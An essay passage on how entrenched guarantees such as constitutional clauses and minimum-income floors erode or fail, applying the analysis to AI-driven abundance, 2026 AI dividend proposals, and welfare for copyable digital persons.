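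Wald's complaint about the rest of the article is more convincing. The article required Congress to regulate banking, capital markets and insurance in a single law. Wald calls this a straitjacket that held up reform of a 1964 banking statute while the markets it governed were changing completely. The court's ruling probably made matters worse, because any Congress that passed the single law would also have brought the cap into force. Köhler suggests that no Congress passed it, perhaps because the cap was unworkable. If so, the cap obstructed reform for 15 years even though it never took effect.

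The danger the provision was meant to address remained real throughout. In July 2000, by Köhler's figures, the interest rates banks charged individuals were about 56 percentage points higher than the rates banks paid for funds. Santin and Faccini Neto (2025), in *Credit market and economic development in Brazil (1916-2021)*, doubt that a preset rate can work in a market economy but still want the state to regulate credit.

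Brazil's 12% cap may not be an example of obsolescence. Afonso notes that it was far below the rates of the time, so if the critics are right, it was unworkable from the start. The single-law requirement is a clearer example, because changes in financial markets during the 1990s made it more burdensome than it had been in 1988.

### A clause that was wrong from the start

Until 1808, the US Constitution stopped Congress from prohibiting the "Migration or Importation of such Persons" as the existing states chose to admit, meaning slaves. The drafters also barred any amendment to this clause before then, so for nearly two decades the slave trade had firmer constitutional protection than free speech. Congress outlawed the trade from January 1, 1808, the first day it could.

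The slave trade clause was wrong from the start, because it protected the buying and selling of human beings. The fault did not depend on any later change in its wording, its enforcement or the facts, and people could already see it at the time. George Mason, a Virginia delegate who himself owned slaves, called the trade "infernal" at the convention of 1787.

The slave-trade clause is about as strong an example as there could be of people entrenching a wrong. Counting it as obsolete would flatter its drafters by implying that it was once a good guarantee. It would also confuse the argument that good guarantees may go out of date with the argument that people sometimes entrench wrongs. The expiry date does not excuse the clause, because the protection was guaranteed until then.

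### Amendment, reinterpretation and disuse

Amendment produces a text that everyone can read, but it is slow even when almost nobody objects. José Serra, who had opposed the Brazilian cap in 1988, proposed its repeal in 1997. A revised version passed its first Senate vote in 1999 by 65 to 2, and its first vote in the lower house in 2003 by 442 to 13. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, and nobody is going to organise that to update the Seventh Amendment's twenty-dollar threshold. Amendment suits failures that hurt somebody influential, which gradual erosion rarely does.

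Courts can reinterpret a provision without a vote in Congress if someone sues and the judges are willing, which is how the Third Amendment came to cover tenants. How far they can go depends on the wording. A judge can plausibly call a tenant a kind of owner, but would struggle to read "twenty" as "four hundred". Reinterpretation can also come too late to help the people who sue, as it did for Engblom and Palmer, who won on the amendment's meaning but received nothing.

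The fastest way to repair an outdated provision is to stop applying it, and the Brazilian government did this with the cap in one day. Wald defends this as a constructive use of administrative and judicial power that kept the financial system running. Berni and da Rosa counter by quoting a newspaper article by Luiz Carlos Mendonça de Barros, a former central bank official who disliked the cap. Four days after the constitution took effect, he wrote that Brazilians owed the cap the same respect as freedom of expression, and that evading it would justify evading other fundamental provisions.

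When an ordinary law goes unenforced, people may respond by putting the rule in the constitution. Supporters of the cap told the assembly that Brazil already had a usury law, which the banks ignored with official approval. Senator Itamar Franco pointed out that a bill to enforce it had been stuck in Congress since 1981. They wrote the cap into the constitution partly because the existing law was not being enforced.

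Disuse is harmless and probably the best course for an idle provision, but it is the most dangerous of the three repairs for a floor that still protects someone, because the officials whom the floor was supposed to restrain may decide that it no longer applies. The lawyer who suspended Brazil's cap worked for the president. He may have been right about the economics, but a less scrupulous government could use the same method on a guarantee that still worked.

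### Provisions that lasted

The examples above are all outdated provisions that are famous because they failed, so we can learn very little from them about how often provisions go out of date.

The sentence after the slave-trade clause protects habeas corpus, the procedure by which a court makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. England had strengthened the procedure by statute in 1679. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that it covered foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, a kind of detention the drafters of 1787 could not have foreseen. Bans on torture have lasted too. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 forbade "cruel and unusual punishments", the Eighth Amendment repeated the phrase a century later, and the UN convention of 1984 bans torture without exception, even in war.

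Both guarantees seem to have stayed in use more because the dangers they address persist than because of their wording. Neither mentions a sum of money or a type of landholding, but the Third Amendment has no number in it either, and it still fell out of use. Governments still imprison people, and some still see an advantage in hurting them, but they have mostly lost interest in quartering soldiers in private homes.

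Habeas corpus has other advantages that a floor may lack. It is mostly procedural and does not list which detentions are lawful, so a legislature can rewrite the criminal law without changing it. The US government can also suspend it during rebellion or invasion, as it did in the Civil War. Its survival is therefore better evidence that procedures can last than that guaranteed outcomes can.

The ban on torture is a closer comparison because it fixes an outcome. Refraining from torturing a million people costs no more than refraining from torturing one, but an income floor costs more as it covers more people.

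A provision that lasts may still not protect people consistently. In 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that physical pain had to be as severe as that of organ failure or death to count as torture. The department withdrew the advice in 2004, but by then interrogators had waterboarded prisoners. The broad wording of the ban on torture kept it from going out of date, but also gave those lawyers room to narrow it.

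Two lists of provisions, one chosen because they failed and the other because they survived, can suggest why some provisions last but can't test those explanations. A fairer sample would be everything that one group of drafters entrenched at one time, such as the first ten amendments to the US Constitution, which took effect in 1791. After 235 years, courts rarely apply the Third, on quartering soldiers, and inflation has eroded the Seventh's twenty-dollar threshold for jury trials, though the jury right itself still works. Courts continue to apply the guarantees on speech, searches, self-incrimination and punishment. People argue about whether some of the others, especially the right to bear arms, still suit modern conditions, but by a rough count one or two of the ten have clearly failed.

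That record is better than the famous examples suggest. But a sample of ten is small, and it comes from a document that has lasted far longer than most national constitutions. The record might look much worse if the sample included constitutions that have been replaced.

### Slow change and sudden change

Even a reliable failure rate for the past would not be a forecast for the transition. At 17.7% a month, prices rise about sevenfold in a year, roughly as much as they would in four centuries at half a percent a year. English legislators had all that time to update the forty shillings and did not. Brazilians faced erosion on the same scale within a year and responded by letting the provision fall into disuse.

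A sudden transition would probably push governments the same way. Taking six years to pass an uncontroversial amendment is tolerable when markets change over a decade, but it would be far too slow if the number of claimants doubled in an afternoon. Power would then shift to whoever could declare a floor suspended at short notice. History gives more reason to worry about that shift than about the wording of any particular floor.

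Sudden change could also cause failures that gradual change rarely does. When conditions change one at a time, legislators can adjust one guarantee before the next comes under strain. If prices, lifespans and the number of people all changed within a few years, welfare floors that had never conflicted might become impossible to meet together before legislators had revised any of them.

Some lessons from these cases still apply because they rest on arithmetic and incentives. A fixed sum loses value whenever prices rise, whether quickly or slowly, and people will manufacture whatever status the law rewards if it is easy enough to do so. These lessons apply most directly to abundance and are a weaker guide to uploading and copying, because the claimants in all these cases stayed much the same. An English landowner who divided one field into ten to create more votes still had to find ten men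 to cast them.

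## A minimum income when goods become abundant

Prices and output affect a minimum income more directly than any other floor, because somebody has to decide how much it pays. Drafters can do that in at least five ways:

- A sum of money, such as $15,000 a year.
- A price-indexed sum: however many dollars it takes each year to buy what $15,000 buys now.
- A list of goods, such as a small flat, enough food, heating and a bus pass.
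- A share of average income or of total output, such as 19% of the average.
- A capability, meaning something a person is actually able to do or be, such as staying healthy and taking part in ordinary social life.

All five might give the same person the same standard of living on the day the law takes effect, but they give different standards of living once prices or average incomes change. The Marshall Islands' $200 a quarter is a sum of money. The principle on material security in *Human Dignity*, which promises enough for flourishing in a world of great abundance, is closest to a capability.

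### Two American numbers

Mollie Orshansky of the US Social Security Administration devised the American poverty line in the early 1960s. A 1955 survey had found that families spent about a third of their after-tax income on food. Orshansky took the cheapest food plan published by the Department of Agriculture and, for families of three or more, multiplied its cost by three. In 1968 her agency wanted to raise the line to reflect higher living standards, but the Bureau of the Budget blocked the increase. Since 1969 the government has raised the line only in step with consumer prices.

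So a measure that started from a list of food became a sum indexed to prices. American households now spend about an eighth of their budgets on food, so repeating Orshansky's calculation today would mean multiplying the cost of food by about eight. The line for a family of four was about half the median family income in the early 1960s and is now less than a third. An income at the line still buys roughly what it bought in 1969, but it marks a much lower position in American society. Whether the line has eroded therefore depends on what it was for.

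A welfare floor can also become outdated when only some of its amounts are indexed. Congress indexed the monthly payment of Supplemental Security Income, a federal programme for poor people who are old, blind or disabled, but not the programme's limit on savings. A single recipient may own no more than $2,000, not counting a home, a car and a few other things, and that limit has not changed since 1989. It then equalled more than five months of the maximum federal payment, which was $368. In 2026 the payment is $994, so the limit equals about two months. If Congress had indexed the limit too, it would now be above $5,000. The payment has kept its purchasing power, but a recipient who saves up for the deposit on a flat may lose eligibility.

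### The gold clauses

Indexing also works only as long as the legislature allows it. Until 1933 many American bonds and long leases contained gold clauses, which protected creditors against a fall in the dollar by letting them demand payment in gold or its dollar equivalent. In June 1933 Congress voided the clauses in both existing and new contracts. The following January the government devalued the dollar, the event the clauses were meant to guard against, by raising the official price of gold from $20.67 an ounce to $35.

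The holder of a railway bond with a $22.50 coupon demanded $38.10, the new dollar value of the same amount of gold. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four. In a companion case about the government's own bonds, the court held that Congress had no power to break its promise, but it awarded the bondholder nothing extra because he had not shown a loss.

Congress had a serious reason to void the gold clauses in 1933. Borrowers earned ordinary dollars, in a depression, and the clauses would have raised their debts by 69% overnight. A government that had promised an indexed income would face similar pressure to break its promise, because the index matters most when prices move furthest, which is also when honouring it costs most. Congress has allowed gold clauses in new contracts since October 1977, but that did not restore the ones it voided in 1933.

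### Twenty years at 30%

Suppose a country's average income is $80,000 a year and its income floor is $15,000. Output then grows by 30% a year for 20 years, while the general price level and the number of claimants stay the same. This growth rate is an extreme assumption. Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), and the example extends the highest forecast for another ten years. In the modest scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

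Output grows by a factor of 1.3^20, or about 190, and average income reaches about $15.2 million. A floor fixed in real terms still pays $15,000, so it falls from 19% of average income to 0.1%. A floor fixed as a share of average income pays about $2.9 million.

Slower growth has the same effect on a smaller scale. With growth of 2.5% a year, average income would be about $131,000 after 20 years, and a floor adjusted only for inflation would fall to 11% of it. A floor set as a fixed sum of money would lose a third of its purchasing power over the same period if prices rose by 2% a year, whatever happened to output.

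The constant share has a practical weakness that hardly shows at present growth rates. Governments calculate average income from past data. If output grows by 30% a year and the payment is based on last year's average, recipients get about 14% of the current average instead of 19%, and a two-year delay cuts that to 11%. If output doubles every year, a one-year delay halves the share. A law that sets the payment at "19% of average income" doesn't specify which year's average to use, and during the transition the choice of year could matter more than the percentage.

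### When rent soars and software is free

The example so far treats everything people buy as one good with one price. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman pointed out that televisions, computers and entertainment had become cheaper in the United States over a couple of decades, while housing, healthcare and higher education had become much more expensive. Altman, who runs OpenAI, thought AI would bring most of these costs down, but he warned that redistribution alone would not work if they kept rising fast.

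The transition could widen the gap. Data centres and robot factories need land and energy, and their owners might outbid people who want the same land for houses and crops. Suppose a recipient now spends $9,000 of the $15,000 on rent, energy and food, and $6,000 on everything else. Over the 20 years, rent, energy and food become 50 times more expensive, while everything else becomes digital and falls to a thousandth of its old price. The same rent, energy and food would then cost $450,000 a year, and everything else would cost $6.

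| Form of floor | What it pays after 20 years | Does it cover $450,000 of rent, energy and food? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of money | $15,000 | For 12 days |
| Price-indexed sum | $9,900 to $450,000 | Depends on the index |
| List of goods | The goods themselves | Yes, if they are on the list |
| Share of average income | $2.9 million | Yes, six times over |
| Capability | Whatever officials judge to be enough | Yes, if they judge correctly |

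The range for the price-indexed sum comes from two choices that few voters would notice. One is whose spending the index is based on. If it is based on the recipient's spending, 60% of which goes to rent, energy and food, the index rises 30-fold and the payment is $450,000. If it is based on the spending of richer households, who spend only 30% of their money on those things, the index rises 15-fold and the payment is $225,000, half of what the recipient needs.

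The other choice is how to average the price changes. The figures above use an ordinary weighted average. A weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the price changes together instead of adding them, gives 50^0.6 × 0.001^0.4, or about 0.66. The payment then falls to $9,900, because the index shows the cost of living falling by a third. This formula assumes that people keep spending the same fraction of their money on each thing, buying more of whatever gets cheaper. That is reasonable for two kinds of apple, and American statisticians use the formula mainly to combine prices of similar items. It is a terrible assumption here, because software cannot replace food.

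Guaranteeing a list of goods works well because the government absorbs any change in prices. The $450,000 would also be only 3% of average income, compared with 11% for the same goods today. But a list leaves out anything its drafters didn't think of. For example, a list written in 1990 might have guaranteed a telephone line but not internet access.

The constant share passes partly because I have assumed that incomes rise faster than rents, which isn't guaranteed. It would fail if rent, energy and food became more than about 317 times as expensive. That is conceivable in places where very rich people or companies want to be, because the supply of land is nearly fixed.

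A capability floor is adequate by definition, but this makes it harder to verify than a fixed sum, because someone has to judge what is adequate. Anyone can check whether $15,000 has arrived, but a recipient who thinks officials have underestimated the cost of a healthy life has to persuade them to raise their estimate.

### Would anyone still need the money?

There is a good case that abundance would make an income floor unnecessary. If Hume was right that plenty makes property pointless, it should make a minimum income pointless too. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes Elon Musk as expecting "no poverty in the future and so no need to save money". *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests more modestly that a tiny amount of redistribution plus private charity might "let even the poor live like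 kings". On this view, the floor's fall from 19% of the average to 0.1% would not matter if $15,000 bought excellent medicine, any education and a large house.

An average income of $15.2 million is compatible with many people having no income at all. Someone with no money and no way to earn any can't buy a loaf of bread, even if it costs a tenth of a cent. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues against the common belief that money will stop mattering, because AI that replaces labour makes factories and data centres more important relative to people and gives society less incentive to care about people. The Astral Codex Ten essay raises the same concern and predicts less redistribution than now, which would make the poor's royal lifestyle depend heavily on charity.

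Goods might become so cheap that someone always gave them away, as cafés give away tap water. Even then, repealing the floor would save almost nothing, because paying everyone $15,000 would cost 0.1% of output. Keeping the floor would also mean it was still in place if a war or a crop failure ended the abundance.

Idleness is therefore a weak argument for repeal, but it could do more damage as an excuse for leaving the amount unchanged. A government that had let the floor fall to 0.1% of the average could say that poverty was over and the payment was obsolete. It might be right, but checking would require knowing what people at the bottom could no longer get.

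### Lakeside plots and linen shirts

One answer is positional goods, such as the best view in town. The economist Fred Hirsch made the idea famous in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), where he argued that as people get richer, they spend a growing share of their incomes competing for these goods. If everybody in a crowd stands on tiptoe, nobody sees any better. Similarly, a degree helps a jobseeker stand out until most applicants have one, and then employers start asking for a second degree.

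Human attention may behave in a similar way. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, opens with "the relational sector", roughly the services that people value because a human provides them, as a candidate for what will stay scarce. For example, machines could make nursing abundant without increasing the time human nurses have to give.

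No income floor can give everyone a positional good. If 1,500 families want the 1,000 plots beside a lake, giving each family another million dollars raises the price of the plots, and 500 families still go without. But the floor can affect whether its recipients can afford to bid. Suppose a modest flat near a city now rents for $8,000 a year, a tenth of average income. If rents keep up with incomes, the same flat will cost $1.52 million a year. An income of $2.9 million would still cover the rent, but $15,000 would cover less than four days.

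That would matter a great deal if the jobs, schools and relatives were all in the city, and much less if the recipient only wanted a fashionable address. Amartya Sen offered a way to distinguish such cases in *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983), part of a dispute with the sociologist Peter Townsend over whether poverty is relative. Sen argued that poverty is absolute in terms of capabilities but often relative in terms of goods. In an example he took from Adam Smith, the ancient Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but a day-labourer in eighteenth-century Europe would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Appearing in public without shame is the same capability in both cases, but it took more clothing in Smith's time.

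By 2046, an AI agent might be a necessity, as a linen shirt was in Adam Smith's day. If landlords, courts and clinics dealt only with applicants' agents, a person without one could not rent a home, bring a lawsuit or see a doctor, even if they were well fed. An income that was ample in 2026 would then be too low if it didn't also cover an agent, even if it still bought everything it used to. If agents were free and homes were cheap, the same income could be 0.1% of the average and still be adequate.

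Whether an income floor is idle or eroded depends on the cost of taking part in the recipient's society, so the floor's ratio to average income does not settle the question. That cost tends to rise with other people's incomes, which is the best reason to prefer a share of average income to a price-indexed sum, but it need not rise at the same rate.

Sen also objected that if everyone's income collapses together, a purely relative measure shows no increase in poverty, even if people are starving. A floor fixed at 19% of the average has the same defect, because after a severe enough crash that share would not buy enough food. Drafters could guarantee a list of basic goods or the share, whichever is worth more. This would cover both a crash and a boom, although someone would still have to keep the list up to date. Sen declined to draw up a fixed list of capabilities that could guide drafters,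 but the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later wrote one.

### The proposals of 2026

Politicians, researchers and AI companies proposed many plans in 2026 for sharing the gains from AI. Most of the detailed ones would pay out a share of something, but few set a minimum.

The most generous proposal is the citizen's dividend in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, the American government would distribute most of its fees from computing and robot permits to all American adults, with payments starting at $45,000 each in 2032 and reaching $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of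 the scenario's text, starts the dividend at $25,000 in 2033 and has it reach $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for extreme deflation. It explains that the plan ties the dividend to computing power because the prices of most other goods are collapsing.

A dividend of this kind would keep up with growth far better than a price-indexed sum, but it is vulnerable because it relies on permit fees. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a scenario in which governments hold growth to one doubling a year by capping computing power and letting firms trade permits. The permits are valuable partly because the cap makes them scarce. If the agreement collapsed and governments stopped limiting computing, the fees could fall sharply while output soared. By then only 8% of Americans would have jobs, so nearly everyone else would depend on the dividend.

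The dividend is also very unequal. Benzinga reports payments averaging $1,200 a year to adults outside the United States and China, rising to $10,000 by 2035, when Americans would get a hundred times as much. If land and energy prices followed American incomes, $10,000 could be an inadequate minimum income.

Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal is smaller and closer to present politics. Fortune (2026) reports that his bill would give the public half of every AI company with annual sales above $200 million. Sanders values the resulting fund at $7 trillion and expects a 5% dividend to pay every American about $1,000 a year. The payment would be a share of AI companies' profits, so the $1,000 is an estimate. If it grew as fast as output in the 30% example, it would reach $190,000 after 20 years, more than twice today's average income but less than half of the $450,000 that rent, energy and food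 would then cost. The sales threshold could cause trouble sooner, because a company might split itself into pieces that each sold $199 million, much as English landowners split their fields to create voters.

Altman's views have shifted, though perhaps less than reports suggest. Knight writes that Altman said in May 2026 that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough, and that he now favours public wealth funds or "universal basic compute". *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem* (Saunders) describes this as a move from income to ownership. *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* (Small, 2026) reports that OpenAI's April 2026 plan proposes a national fund, paid for partly by AI companies, that would give every American a stake in the growth. But ownership was already central to Altman's 2021 essay. Each year, his proposed "American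 Equity Fund" would have collected shares worth 2.5% of large companies' value and cash worth 2.5% of the value of private land, and distributed both to adult citizens.

The 2021 version might work better over time than basic compute. If land became the scarce good, the land tax would bring in more, and recipients would get larger payments as their rents went up. An allotment of computing isn't tied to rents in this way. A fixed quantity would lose value as computing got cheaper. A fixed share of all computing would keep growing, but recipients would still have to exchange some of it for food and housing, at whatever price landlords and farmers would accept.

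In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, a significant fraction of the workforce will probably need long-term support. Taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains could fund a basic income, and "universal capital accounts" are another option. He names no amount, so it is impossible to say how well the payment would suit a world where goods are abundant.

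The trigger for payments is easier to judge. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out responses for three levels of disruption: 5% unemployment, 10%, and an unprecedented level at which sustained income replacement would take over from temporary help. It concedes that some of its proposals may be inadequate before anyone can implement them. The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work. If ten workers in a hundred lose their jobs for good and eight of them stop looking, those losses produce a measured rate of only about 2%. Anthropic also recommends tracking labour-force participation, wages and labour's share of income. A law that relied on the unemployment rate alone would probably start payments too late.

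*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, ranks the main types of proposal by how much control recipients would have over capital, meaning the machines and companies that produce the income. Charity from robot owners would give recipients no control, and a basic income would give them a little through their votes. A sovereign wealth fund would make the state a shareholder, while "universal basic capital" would make each citizen a shareholder. Under the proposal that gives recipients the most control, citizens would own particular machines and hold switches that could shut them down, as a substitute for the strikes that workers can call now.

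Their ranking mostly reflects how easily somebody could cancel each guarantee, which is the problem the gold clauses exposed. It does not follow the five forms of floor. A basic income could be a sum or a share, and universal basic services are a list of goods. Capital accounts guarantee no particular income, because their value depends on the market and on whether the owner has sold them.

Trammell and Ho take seriously the fear that governments would stop supporting people whose labour they no longer needed, but they point out that rich countries already make large transfers to people whose labour they do not value highly, especially the elderly. This is real evidence against the fear, but it comes from countries where most taxpayers still work and expect to grow old. Payments would be harder to stop if citizens owned the capital behind them, but not impossible. Outright ownership did not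 fully protect the bondholders of 1933, and a legislature could tax the dividends from citizens' capital accounts or limit what their shares entitled them to.

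## Copyable persons and the limits of an equal guarantee

The example of 30% growth kept the number of claimants fixed. That assumption is reasonable for humans, who take nine months to produce a baby and about twenty years to raise it, but it would be a poor one for copyable persons. Rapid growth in the number of claimants is a problem for every form of income floor. Even a floor set as a share of average income falls when the population grows faster than the economy, because average income is total income divided by the number of people.

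Four claims bring out the difficulty:

1. The state guarantees every person at least a subsistence income.
2. The state does not rank persons by what they are made of or how they began.
3. Anyone may create as many persons as they can.
4. Resources grow more slowly than copying can.

Any three of these are compatible, but all four can't hold once somebody makes copies as fast as the technology allows, because the claimants multiply, the state may not turn any of them away, and the money runs out. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that principles most people already accept, such as paying benefits without discrimination and leaving people free to reproduce, would let fast-copying digital minds quickly exhaust a basic income. The guarantee and the freedom to copy therefore can't both be honored, and the guarantee can also be exploited.

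Some readers will want to drop the claim about ranking, which Shulman and Bostrom defend with two principles. If two beings function alike and have the same conscious experience, neither their material nor their origin gives one of them a higher moral status. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, observes that these principles protect only conscious minds. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living neurons could accept both principles and still give digital minds no protection.

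But an AI system may not need to be conscious to count as a person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, start from John Rawls's view that citizens count as persons because they have a sense of justice and can form and pursue a conception of a good life. They argue that an AI system could have both capacities without feeling anything. They don't think present systems have them, but if their argument is right, copyable persons could exist before philosophers agree on whether machines can be conscious.

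### Ten months

Suppose the state's budget is fixed at k times what its present claimants need to subsist, and the number of claimants doubles every d months. After t months there are 2^(t/d) times as many claimants, so an equal share of the budget is k / 2^(t/d) times subsistence. It falls below subsistence after d × log2(k) months.

If 8 billion people each need $10,000 a year, a budget of 1,000 times present needs is $80 quadrillion a year, several hundred times what the whole world now produces. If copying doubles the population every month, that budget covers everyone for about 10 months. A budget 1,000 times larger lasts only 20. Growing the original budget by 30% a year adds about a third of a month, and even doubling it every year adds less than a month.

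Ordinary human reproduction is slow enough to avoid this problem. A population that doubles every 30 years grows by about 2.3% a year, and an economy growing by 2.5% a year would outpace it indefinitely.

Monthly doubling is an assumption rather than a forecast, since copies need computers that someone has to build. Shulman and Bostrom think hardware production could expand rapidly as long as the hardware's output covers the cost of making it. Even if only one person in a world of 8 billion began copying themselves each month, and every copy did the same, the original budget would last about 43 months instead of 10.

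An equal payment would become too small for humans to live on before it became too small for digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, so a human would need 120 times as much energy as a digital mind. If that ratio held for all living costs, the payment would fall below human subsistence after 10 months but stay above digital subsistence until about month 17.

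The forum post suggests paying people according to need. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this is unfair to everyone else. Paying by need seems right and would close the seven-month gap, but the budget would still run out for everybody at about month 17. The state would also have to pay by need rather than by how much life each dollar buys, because the second rule would give a digital mind another year before it gave a human another day.

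The post also objects that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds would be cheap to run. If each early emulation needed a warehouse full of hardware, emulations would be the first to fall below the welfare floor.

### Super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom think a low cost of living is one of nine ways a digital mind could become a super-beneficiary, a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such beings "utility monsters". A super-patient, by contrast, is a being whose interests count for more than a human's because it has a higher moral status.

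Another route is speed, since a fast mind gets more experience out of each calendar year, though it has to pay for more hardware. A designed mind might also enjoy things without getting bored or full. Shulman and Bostrom suspect that evolution made human pain more intense than human pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Engineers would not have to copy that imbalance. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a mind could also be given desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as the desire that there be at least fourteen stars.

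Their list also includes fast reproduction, which the forum post calls a confusion. A large population may produce more well-being in total, but that doesn't make any of its members more efficient.

A floor promises each person enough, so a super-beneficiary with modest needs costs little to cover. Super-beneficiaries threaten humans mainly under rules that send resources wherever they do the most good. Shulman and Bostrom accept that simple utilitarianism, if everyone complied with it, would require us to hand over everything to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once we were no longer useful. An income floor would protect humans against such a rule. But the floor fails if there are too many claimants, and even ordinary minds could become that numerous.

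### Would the market stop it?

Copies cost money to run, so people might not make so many. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading-group discussion of a book by Bostrom, one contributor asks whether each family of copies could be responsible for its own upkeep, and another replies that this happens by default in a simple market economy. As energy and hardware became scarcer, copying would become more expensive and people would do it less.

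In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. She agrees to be copied if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. The copy can start with no money and borrow to buy its own hardware. As long as lawyers earn more than her minimum, she keeps agreeing, and the growing number of lawyers pushes their wages down. Most uploads might refuse, but if even a few were willing, wages would soon fall to roughly the lowest amount any of them would accept, and many other lawyers would lose their jobs.

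Gizmodo quotes Hanson's later formula, in which an emulation's wage is the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. If hardware costs $1,000 a year and a $100,000 training is spread over 10,000 copies, the wage is about $1,010 plus the extra, which would not keep a human alive in most rich countries.

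So the market limits copying only once copies earn little more than they cost to run. A guaranteed income would weaken that limit, because a creator would no longer need to consider whether a copy could support itself. The argument that markets will limit copying is strongest if copies have no claim on the state, which means giving up the guarantee for them.

Hanson is fairly optimistic. He expects total wealth to rise, and people who own shares or land could get richer even as their wages collapsed. According to a post on Econlib, biological humans would similarly live far above subsistence because they would own land, capital and "vast numbers of robots". These gains would do little for people whose only asset is the ability to work, who most need an income floor. Hanson recommends that people diversify in advance, for example by selling part of their future wages, but he admits that many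 may not do so and may later demand help. In that case he would rather tax uploads and copies than ban them. He notes that if we count each copy separately, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

### Bonds and birth quotas

If the market won't limit copying soon enough, the law could. Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. They expect we would restrict reproduction, since otherwise a few irresponsible parents could bankrupt any welfare system. If we would accept such rules for ourselves, they argue, we may apply similar ones to digital minds with similar powers. The restriction would depend on how fast someone can reproduce, whatever they are made of.

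One such rule would make creators post a bond large enough to meet the new person's needs. For someone who might live indefinitely, the bond must equal a year's needs divided by the real interest rate. At 4%, that is about $2,100 for a digital mind that needs $83 a year and $250,000 for a human who needs $10,000. A billionaire could afford bonds for nearly half a million copies, but most couples could not afford the bond for one baby if the same rule applied to them.

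A bond can also run out while the copy is still alive. This may happen if interest rates fall or electricity prices rise, and the state must then either pay or let the copy fall below the floor. Creators might also borrow the money for the bond and leave the copy to repay it, as Hanson's uploads repay loans for their hardware, so the copy would start life with both a guaranteed income and a debt equal to the bond.

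A quota limits numbers directly, but it has to cap the total number of new persons per year, at a rate the budget can match. A limit of one copy per person would not be enough. If each new copy can use its own allowance within an hour, the population grows by its original size every hour and is a thousand times larger in about six weeks.

Quotas are also hard to enforce. In his blog post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson argues that limits on reproduction would tempt people to keep emulations as slaves. If an emulation costs $10 a year to run but the limits keep market wages at $100, anyone with a hidden computer can keep the difference by illegally copying a worker and forcing the copy to work. He compares this with Russia, where serfdom spread after new land made labour scarce and free workers expensive. His remedy is to let wages fall to near subsistence. That might well reduce slavery,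 but by making free workers almost as poor as slaves. The alternative is inspection, and in their 2023 paper Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to monitor privately owned computers capable of housing minds.

The twelve principles avoid a direct clash with quotas because they contain no right to have children. In *Human Dignity*, Cotton-Barratt wonders whether bodily integrity implicitly protects such a right. He also wonders whether the omission was deliberate, because exponential population growth would eventually undercut some of the other principles by bringing Malthusian conditions, in which the population grows until most people live at subsistence level.

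The omission gives governments too much discretion. Bodily integrity would protect people from forced sterilisation, but it would not cover copying a digital mind, which doesn't involve anyone's body. A government that followed the principles could limit copying, as the arithmetic requires, but it might also be free to impose unnecessary limits, such as fining couples for having a second child. Drafters could instead guarantee reproduction at something like the usual human rate, but usual rates vary. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century. With 25 years between generations, a community like that grows by about 6% a year, faster than most economies, although legislators would have decades to respond.

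### One share for all the copies

The state could give each original person one share for their copies to divide, instead of limiting copying. A contributor to *Superintelligence 18* develops this idea into "citizen units". A unit might be one person or a billion copies of that person, but it would have a fixed number of votes and one basic income, perhaps a constant fraction of the economy. Copying would then take nothing from other people and would not threaten the state's budget.

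The copies would be less safe, because an income of $15,000 divided among 1,000 copies is $15 each, so they may start below the floor. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, describes a "fission-fusion monster", a humanlike mind that is one individual on Monday, a thousand on Tuesday and one again on Wednesday, with the memories of all thousand. On Thursday it divides into a thousand again, and 200 of them decide to lead separate lives. If each copy gets a full share, the monster can divide just before every payment and merge afterwards. If all the copies split one share, the 200 must either live in poverty or merge back into the others, which Schwitzgebel thinks might resemble a death sentence.

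A single share is defensible to some extent when copying is voluntary, because every copy remembers having just agreed to the division. Whether it did agree depends on whether it is the same person as the original. This defence does not cover stolen copies. Hanson warns that an upload who loses one copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies working as slaves. If the police freed them, sharing a single income would leave the victims destitute.

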